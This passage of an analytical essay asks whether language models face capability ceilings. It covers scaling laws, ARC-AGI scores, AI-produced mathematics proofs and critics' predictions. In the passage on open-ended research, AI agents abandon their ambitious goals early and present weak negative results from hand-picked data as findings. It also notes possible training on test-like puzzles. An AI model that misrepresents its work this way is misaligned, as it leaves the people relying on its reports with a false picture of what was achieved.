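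If a check catches and repairs 90% of errors, a model with 99% accuracy per step behaves like one with 99.9%, and the task length it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. A second check that catches 90% of the remaining errors raises this to about 6,900. With five such checks, the model has about a 90% chance of completing a million steps. The number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so even extremely long tasks remain feasible. The mathematician John von Neumann used similar reasoning in the 1950s to show how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts.

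The checks have to be reasonably independent, though, because a model that misreads an instruction may misread it the same way when it looks again. Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to verify their own answers did not fully solve self-conditioning, and that taking a majority vote among several attempts helped only a little. Outside checks, such as running a program or having software verify a proof, are more promising. They are easy to get in programming and mathematics but much harder to get in work like running a political campaign, where a mistake may not show until the votes are counted.

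LeCun's conclusion would follow if models had a fixed minimum error rate and could not recover from mistakes. The experiment suggests that error rates depend on how developers train the models, and nobody has proved that a minimum exists.

### Is there a rocket equation for language models?

The rocket equation can show before launch that a given rocket will not reach its destination, however well it flies.

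At least one older kind of language model faces a limit that is just as clear. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two unfinished sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". Both stop at "out of", so a trigram model has to treat them identically and will be wrong at least half the time. One can work this out before building the model, and more training text would not help. This is much like the case of the tower, and getting past the limit again took a different method, one that could use words from further back.

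For a model with a chain of thought, one can calculate similar limits on some specific tasks. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With d disks, the shortest solution has 2^d − 1 moves. If a model needs 10 tokens to write each move and has room for T tokens, the largest puzzle it can write out in full has

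d = log₂(T/10 + 1)

disks, rounded down. Room for 200,000 tokens allows 14 disks, and doubling the room adds only one more. The cost grows exponentially with the goal, as it does for a rocket. But the limit applies only to a model that has to write out every move itself. One that can run code needs just a few lines to print the solution for 20 disks.

LeCun's formula looks even more like the rocket equation, since both use a logarithm to calculate a maximum range from a measured property of the machine. But chemistry sets an upper limit on exhaust speed, and no known result sets one on accuracy per step.

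The other difficulty is that the goal is uncertain, whether it is measured in steps or in computing power. The shortest solution to a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes exactly 1,048,575 moves, but nobody knows the fewest steps needed to run a company or cure a disease.

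## Predicted ceilings and what later models did

Language models have no known equivalent of the rocket equation, so most claims about their limits are informal predictions. Critics name something the models will never do, and the prediction can be checked against later models. In a March 2025 essay, Carlini lists three such limits, besides finite computational depth, that a reasonable person might propose: language models can't learn from a few examples, can't do better than their training data and can't produce new knowledge.

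### Learning from a few examples

A model that can't learn from a few examples could never pick up a new board game by reading the rules, or a new programming language by reading the manual. Carlini already considered the claim that models have this limit partly wrong in 2025, because OpenAI's o3 could solve puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI after seeing fewer than four examples of each, although it was very expensive to run.

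The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the original set and about 300 seconds for one in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025. Models that only predict text did badly on the original set for years, and the newest ones were still doing badly in March 2026. Models that reason before answering did far better. The leading models scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reported that the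 model scored 95.0%.

Some of this rise probably came from training on similar puzzles. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while reasoning about a puzzle, used ARC-AGI's number code for colours without having been given the code, presumably because it had been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI data. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by computer and train on the ones that work, so the test puzzles may closely resemble ones used in training.

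ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, makes practice harder. It consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with the median person who finished the level. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people could solve all of them. (This doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.)

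The best model scored 0.50% in the spring of 2026. By September, Astra had reached 62.7% under the same standard conditions. The foundation's staff had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. But with better memory, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

The line was about learning a new game, and Astra learned new games without a rule book. A critic could still correctly say that these models did not learn from little data as a child does, because they had first read much of the internet, but that is a different claim.

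### Why 99.9% and 62.7% are both right

Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI advertised that number. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, sends the model's moves back to the game and controls what the model can remember.

OpenAI had looked into this in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

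ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both arrangements. The "Provider Adapter" is the one that keeps the reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the many reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison credits the new model with the whole gain, though part of it came from better memory. Measuring progress since March requires comparing 0.50% with 62.7%.

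The higher score is fair evidence of whether a language model can learn an unfamiliar game at all. The adapter contains no information about the games, and a person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly. However, ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of the real world has neither.

### Doing better than the training data

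It seems obvious that a model trained to imitate people cannot surpass the people it imitates. Carlini's counterexample was a chess experiment.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of chess games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

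The trick lies in how the software picks a move. If the model gives move i the probability pᵢ, the software can pick it with probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ pⱼ^(1/τ)

where τ is a setting called the temperature. At τ = 1 the model copies the players' habits, including their mistakes. Suppose that 40% of players would find the best move in some position and the rest would split evenly among three blunders. The model then finds the best move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5 this rises to 57%, and at τ = 0.1 to 99.7%. The software is in effect holding a vote among the players, and a crowd that disagrees about how to go wrong can still be right.

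Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting a model can't beat its best teacher without lowering the temperature. Lowering it was not enough for the model trained on players rated up to 1500, which did not exceed 1500. They attribute this to less variety in its data. A lower temperature favours the most common move, so it doesn't correct a mistake that most players make.

So the chess result narrowly refutes Carlini's statement as he worded it. Voting removes errors without adding ideas, so polling beginners could not produce world-champion play.

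Reinforcement learning goes much further because it doesn't depend on good examples. Carlini compares the training of DeepSeek's r1 with that of AlphaZero, which became extremely strong at Go by playing against itself. This method needs a reliable way to tell a win from a loss, or a right answer from a wrong one. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation argued that reasoning models could automate a field if they had enough knowledge of it and could get exact feedback on whether their answers were correct. On that account, the quality of the training text matters less than whether anyone can check the results, and checking is easiest in mathematics.

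### Producing new knowledge

Carlini thought this might be the last barrier, and that language models might never cross it. He also found it hard to state, since most new ideas are old ideas applied to a different problem. Some of his own best-known research, for example, came from applying code-breaking techniques to language models.

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The company's researchers quickly backed down, according to The Decoder. The model had found existing papers that solved the problems. This is useful, but it is literature search rather than new mathematics.

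FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. So models can now solve problems that would challenge specialists, but this doesn't show that they can produce new knowledge, because the mathematicians already knew the answers.

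A better test uses problems that nobody has solved. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 Erdős problems that he considered difficult and important, all open in August 2026. The model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Five leading models each got one attempt per problem, with 300 dollars and 72 hours of working time.

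Four of the models solved no problems. Astra solved two, proving one conjecture and finding a counterexample to another. It solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. The whole effort cost over $220,000.

Astra's score of two out of 68 is much stronger evidence on this question than the 97.6%, because an outsider chose the problems, the failures are on record, and no solutions existed for the model to have read. The score may understate what Astra can do, since writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May, its argument filled 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

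By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions arrived on a single day.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results in most areas of mathematics.

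The October release gave outsiders a way to estimate the model's success rate, which earlier announcements had not. When OpenAI presented ten results in August, one of its researchers admitted that the model had also failed on other major problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company did not say how many. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of attempts behind the October release at about 4,000. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those it tried. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between 100 and 1,000 dollars in computing.

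If the proofs are right, a 6% success rate is extraordinary for open research problems, though it would be poor for a student doing exercises.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Leech and colleagues say that repairs on this scale are normal at the frontier of mathematics. They also found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

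That last step matters because Lean can only check that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and supplied a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Epoch AI avoids this difficulty in its test by setting the Lean statement before any model starts work.

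### Who has checked the proofs since

At the end of October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians had never shown that it makes sense without approximations. A committee of five physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, after checking that the Lean statement was the right one. The committee members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

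The check was real but not fully independent. OpenAI appointed the committee, and its members used Astra to help them read the Lean code, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI's 'shepherds' affirm blockbuster physics result*.

Other claims have weaker support. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with help from the company's model, Claude. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, adds that researchers have verified the proof, but this is a second-hand account of a check by unnamed people, so it is too early to rely on it. The same page quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another great problem. Kim says the proof has simplified his own work, but that nobody has finished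 checking it and he doesn't know whether anyone understands it.

On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that certain formulas are easy to define but cannot be calculated efficiently. Three separately written checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), but no full review by human mathematicians is on record. If the proof is correct, a language model has found a limit of the task that applies to every algorithm of that kind, including any the model might run itself.

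Peer review has confirmed some less spectacular work. In May, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported on Axiom, a company whose system translates a problem into Lean and searches for a proof, while a separate program checks each step.

Astra's two proofs in Epoch AI's test are enough to settle Carlini's line, even without the contested results on this list. The proofs were new, and a computer has checked them against statements fixed beforehand, so they show that language models can produce new knowledge in mathematics.

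A critic could make the narrower claim that the models only recombine what people already knew. The Yang–Mills proof gives this some support. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks that "ten Balabans" would have finished the job by the 1990s. But most mathematicians also build on earlier techniques, and people still call their results new. Witten sees no similar starting point for the other half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". His prediction is worth keeping because it names a definite problem and gives a reason.

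### Research without an answer key

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, and in one careful test of such work the models failed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made them public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

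The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to those of the human teams. They then tested the ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as findings. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They had instructions to get reviews from other AI tools, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance across dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers. When they finished, they had hours left and more than half of their budget unspent, but the papers failed by their own standards.

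Two papers are a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. But the AI reviewers had no approach of their own to favor and raised many of the same complaints, so bias doesn't explain much of the result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures.

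Kirgis and colleagues claim this finding only for the models of mid-2026, and Astra came out soon afterwards. The agents' main weakness was judging whether work was good enough, which a proof checker does for a mathematician. Nobody yet knows whether training can supply that judgement in fields where no program can mark the answers. If it can't, the weakness would be a lasting limit of the method and would matter much more than any puzzle score.

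### What would prove LeCun and Marcus wrong

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, are probably the best-known critics of language models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but won't be a language model, while Marcus expects it to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Neither had changed his position by September 2026. Alliancy reported that LeCun still saw no route from language models to human-level intelligence, and Expansión reported that Marcus disputed the claim that Astra was AGI.

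As stated, LeCun's claim fails if somebody builds an AGI that is a language model, and Marcus's fails if somebody builds one from deep learning alone. No result on ARC-AGI or in mathematics can refute either claim, because both are about AGI and nobody says that solving such problems is enough to qualify. Such predictions are legitimate, but they can be wrong for years before anyone finds out.

Such a prediction would also be hard to settle afterwards. In one experiment that ARC Prize describes, Astra could run code while playing, and it wrote its own map readers, search programs and planners for each game. Both sides could claim this example, because it could count as deep learning alone or as deep learning combined with the rule-based programs that Marcus has in mind. LeCun's version has a similar problem, since developers now train language models on so much besides predicting text that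 people may disagree about whether they still count as language models.

Carlini proposed a test that would be easier to judge. He offered to write a paper with anyone who could produce a set of tasks that people find trivial but that the coauthor was confident no model would solve soon. They would then wait a year or two to see whether models could solve them. He thought there was about a 70% chance that models would succeed.

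ARC-AGI-3 comes close to meeting those terms, although its makers never bet that it would last. Untrained people could solve it, while the best models scored under 1% at its launch. About six months later, Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. Either result seems to support Carlini's view.

### How much a run of broken lines proves

Predictions that models will never do some specific thing have a bad record. Carlini mentions that in several cases an existing model could already do the thing when the critic said it couldn't. But it is easy to read too much into a list of failed predictions.

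Collections of these predictions overrepresent the wrong ones. When a model does something "impossible", it makes the news and somebody finds the old quotation, but a correct prediction of failure produces no event to report. While GPT-5 was a leading model, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs by various systems on FrontierMath and found that at least one of them had solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it estimated that with further attempts the share solved would probably level off below 70%. That may well have been right for those models, but newer models then did much better, and hardly anyone remembers the estimate as a success.

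Developers also work on whatever critics say is impossible, at least when the claim comes with a public test. This can produce a real ability or a model that has practised for the test, as probably happened to some extent with ARC-AGI-2. Such practice is less of a concern with the open Erdős problems, since nobody could train a model on solutions that didn't exist.

The predicted ceilings are not independent either. Learning from a few examples, reasoning for many steps and surpassing the training data look like separate barriers, but models got past all three largely because developers trained them by reinforcement learning to reason at length. These successes may therefore reflect one breakthrough rather than three, which would make them weaker evidence that models will get past the next barrier.

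Finally, critics tend to predict limits just beyond what current models can do, because that is where they see the failures. Later models could pass every one of these limits even if a real limit lies further on. Similarly, if people had said that no straight-sided brick tower would pass 100 metres, then 200, then 500, builders could have proved them wrong each time and would still have had to stop at about 3.5 kilometres.

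A rough calculation shows how much to update. Suppose that someone gives even odds that language models will hit a ceiling before human level, and thinks it equally likely to lie at any of ten steps along the way. After the models pass five of the steps, half of the ceiling's original 50% is gone, and its probability falls to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 33%

This is a substantial change, but a one-in-three chance of a ceiling is still high. That figure also depends on treating the ten steps as equally hard. Bar-Hillel noted that in machine translation, the simplest problems were solved first. If our forecaster had put nine-tenths of the ceiling's probability on the last five steps, the same five successes would lower the chance of a ceiling only from 50% to about 47%.

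## What scaling laws say about levelling off

How much a run of passed tests should lower the odds of a ceiling depends on where the ceiling is likely to be, and the tests are poor evidence of that. Developers have a more systematic record in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. The usual formula includes a term for the error that would remain with unlimited resources, which is the closest the field has to a calculated limit.

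### The formula and its history

A language model's loss on each token of a text is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token before seeing it. The loss is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. As long as nothing else held a model back, its loss L fell as a power of its number of parameters N:

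L = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, so it falls by 5%. Data and compute followed similar laws, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050.

This version sets no minimum loss above zero, so a large enough network would predict every word perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues knew this was impossible, because nobody can be sure what a writer will put next, so they tried to estimate where the trend would level off. They had concluded that developers should use extra compute mostly for bigger networks and only a little for more data. But if data grew that slowly, the law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The two predictions met at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. They conjectured that transformers might reach their maximum performance there,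 having extracted all the reliable information in text. They warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

By late 2024, the largest training runs had used about 100 times that much compute, and models were still improving. The conjecture failed because the advice about data was wrong.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. To test this finding, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters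 but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues also proposed the formula that is now standard:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the loss caused by the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss caused by its limited training. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if N and D were both infinite. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to the results of training runs.

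The first published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's figures, and the published formula did not fit them. Its margins of error were also implausibly narrow. Getting them that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had done fewer than 500. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding in the published paper had made the fit worse still. The corrected formula is

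L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### What ten times the compute buys

Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of compute C, a bigger network has to make do with fewer tokens. The best compromise is the point where shifting a little compute from one to the other makes no difference to the loss. With the corrected constants, N should then grow as C^0.51 and D as C^0.49. Substituting these into the formula shows that both of the reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

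L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β)) = C^(−0.178)

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the reducible loss by about a third (a factor of 10^(−0.178), or 0.66). Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute (2^(1/0.178)). The table starts from the compute used for Chinchilla.

| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
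| 10 | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 1.848 | 0.015 |

Each tenfold increase reduces loss by less than the one before. This has been true since the smallest models, so diminishing returns are not a sign of a recent problem. But the gains don't stop in any row of the table. Each tenfold increase removes a third of the remaining reducible loss. If models were approaching a point where gains stop, that fraction would shrink towards zero.

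These numbers are much less exact than they look. With DeepMind's original constants, halving the reducible loss takes 88 times the compute instead of 49. The floor, E, is also uncertain. It is 1.69 in the original fit, 1.82 in the corrected one, and 1.89 if the corrected fit includes five unusual runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had left out. That range of 0.2 is more than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss, so nobody knows very well how far above the floor Chinchilla was.

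It is also unclear how far the formula holds beyond the runs used to fit it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, using a similar formula with a floor. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that DeepMind's formula becomes less accurate as the gap in compute grows between the runs used to fit it and the larger runs it predicts. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula. In one test, its error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the standard formula's, but in another the two errors were almost equal.

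*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers, shows that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the recommended balance of model size and training data holds under various changes to the analysis. I would trust the formula to plan the next training run, but not to describe a model with a million times the compute.

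### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on capability

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, meaning the uncertainty that even an ideal predictor would have. If a story begins "Her favourite colour was", the next word depends on a choice the writer has not yet revealed, so no predictor, however intelligent, could be certain of it.

A loss of 1.82 corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of about 16%, on a geometric average. Chinchilla's loss corresponds to about 14%. This small gap doesn't necessarily mean that language models have almost nothing left to learn.

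That would be a mistake, because the average counts every token equally. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on getting a difficult piece of reasoning right, and that a better model gives these tokens a probability of 90% instead of 10%. Its average loss falls by

ln(9)/1,000 ≈ 0.002

which is about 4% of the gain from the first tenfold increase in the table. A model could go from usually failing at the reasoning to usually succeeding, and the change would hardly show in the loss. Gopher and Chinchilla are a real example of a small difference that mattered. The corrected formula puts their losses at 2.000 and 1.974, yet Chinchilla did much better on the exam.

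Kaplan and colleagues suggested a thought experiment in which a string of random tokens is added to every passage. Every model's loss goes up by the same amount, and the percentage differences between models shrink, but none of the models has become less capable. They concluded that the distance above the floor is a more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in it could greatly improve what a model can do.

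A predictor that reached the floor would also be far beyond human level at some tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the example of a text that lists a large number followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. The writer can produce the list by multiplying primes, but a predictor has to factorise the number to know what comes next. An ideal predictor would get the primes right, because the entropy of text includes only the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited time to work from the preceding words. Real models will never be ideal predictors because calculation takes computing power, which E does not account for.

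The floor doesn't apply to reinforcement learning at all, since that rewards correct answers instead of accurate predictions of text.

The loss is equally weak evidence for optimism. In Fortune (2025), Gary Marcus recalled his March 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall", where he objected that the measures that had scaled were not the ones that mattered most. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier written that researchers still needed to find out whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks. It often has, but a forecaster who extends the loss curve by three orders of magnitude still needs a separate argument about what a model with the predicted loss could do.

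### Comparison with the rocket equation

If R is the reducible loss, we can rewrite the power law as

ln(R₀/R₁) = 0.178 × ln(C₁/C₀)

Written in logarithms, a scaling law for compute has the same form as the rocket equation, Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁). Compute takes the place of mass, and the scaling exponent takes the place of exhaust speed. In both cases, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the input by the same factor.

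The resemblance is limited. The rocket equation follows from the conservation of momentum, so engineers can rely on it for a rocket ten times larger than any they have built. The exponent of 0.178 comes from a few hundred training runs, and it was 0.155 before a problem in the fitting software was fixed. No known law limits the training exponent the way chemistry limits the exhaust speed u. According to *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), Sorscher and colleagues found that selecting the training data carefully can beat a power law, both in theory and in practice.

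The left-hand sides also differ, because engineers know what delta-v a journey needs, but nobody knows what value of ln(R₀/R₁) any job needs. The logarithm is a convenient scale on which the gains look steady, but the same gains shrink when measured by the loss itself.

### Theories of why scaling works

A theory that explained the exponents could better justify the formula and might show where it stops working. Researchers have made progress towards such a theory since 2025.

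One explanation starts with the limited number of dimensions inside a network. A model represents each token or concept as a direction in a space with a few thousand dimensions, but it has to represent over 50,000 tokens and many more concepts. A space can hold only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, for example three in three-dimensional space. If a model stores more directions than that, some have to overlap, and activating one concept slightly activates the ones it overlaps with. Researchers call this superposition.

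*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied a toy network that had to represent many features in fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the network stored only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When it stored all the features with overlaps, the loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a wide range of frequency distributions. This is because when many directions are spread as evenly as possible in m dimensions, the squared overlap between any two is about 1/m.

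In four families of real models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the loss fell as m^(−0.91), close to the predicted m^(−1). Chinchilla's exponents implied about m^(−0.88).

Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of scaling is reaching its limits, because making networks wider is an inefficient way to reduce the overlaps. That is a claim about cost, and they propose training methods that would get more out of smaller models. Their geometry does contain a point where the law breaks down. With ν directions, the smallest possible value of the largest overlap is

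√((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)))

which reaches zero when m equals ν. Once a network has a dimension for every feature, the overlaps can disappear altogether, so in this theory the law would fail because the loss fell faster than predicted. But real networks are nowhere near having a dimension for every concept. Liu and colleagues also expect depth to matter more than width in models above 70 billion parameters, and they have no formula for its effect.

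Cagnetta and colleagues explain the exponent for data instead. A word can help predict another word 100 tokens later, but a model can learn this only if it has seen enough text to tell a real connection from a coincidence. Suppose the connections between words at distance n weaken as n^(−β). In a training text of P tokens, the random noise is about P^(−1/2), so the model can detect connections up to a distance of

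n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

Suppose also that when the reader can see n earlier words, the uncertainty about the next word exceeds its floor by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). Under both assumptions, the reducible loss should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

Both β and γ are properties of the language. Cagnetta and colleagues measured them on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The exponents they predicted from these measurements, with no adjustable constants, closely matched those of small transformers they trained on the same texts. Consistent with this explanation, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds similar exponents for a quite different kind of model, which fills in masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

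This theory assumes that the model can read much further back than n*. But n* grows with the training data, and once it reaches the longest passage the model can take in, more data stops helping in this way. This is a limit of the method, and developers already know how to raise it by building models that take in longer passages.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives neural scaling in a third way, from the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare. It leaves open why the entropy of language follows a power law. Several theories can thus produce roughly the same curve, so the curve alone cannot show which is right. None of them predicts a level of capability at which progress would stop.

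### GPT-4.5 and the cost of accuracy

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Carlini took it as a possible early sign of a plateau, because it was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. He imagined a future in which developers spend ten times as much on training and get a model that costs ten times as much to run but is only slightly better than the last one.

OpenAI has not published the compute behind GPT-4.5. If it was about ten times that of GPT-4, as many outsiders assumed, the formula predicts that the reducible loss fell by a third. GPT-4.5's modest improvement is therefore not evidence that progress has slowed more than the formula predicts. It does suggest that customers may not think a reduction of that size is worth the money.

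Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that the price is hopeless. They compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, a method that estimates a result from random samples. Its error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so an error ten times smaller takes 100 times the work, which scientists already consider expensive. For language models they take a generous exponent of 0.1 from Kaplan and colleagues. Reducing the error tenfold then takes

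10^(1/0.1) = 10¹⁰

times the resources. With the exponent for compute, 0.05, it takes 10²⁰ times. They conclude that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for science. (They define a wall as the point where extra resources make results worse, and by that definition they call the models "wall-free, for now".)

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the loss can fall to zero. Most of the loss is E, the irreducible part, so no amount of compute can reduce the total tenfold, and doing so is unnecessary. Reducing the rest tenfold would take 10^(1/0.178), or about 400,000, times the compute under the corrected formula. That is still an enormous amount, but it is smaller than 10²⁰ by a factor of more than 10¹⁴.

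Coveney and Succi concede that the loss is not a true measure of error, since a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. They say the difference between loss and error would disappear if models had to do quantitative work. I doubt this, because an answer to an arithmetic problem is right or wrong, and a model can become much more accurate at arithmetic while its average loss on ordinary text barely moves. They also restrict their argument to models without reasoning training, noting that GPT-4.5 did not have that training while o3 did. This restriction leaves out the main way developers have since improved accuracy in mathematics and science. Their argument is a good one against expecting reliable science from larger text predictors alone.

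### The supply of human text

Data is a more definite constraint. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would have used all of it at some time between 2026 and 2032. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a network of 15 trillion parameters and a training run of

6 × 1.5 × 10¹³ × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

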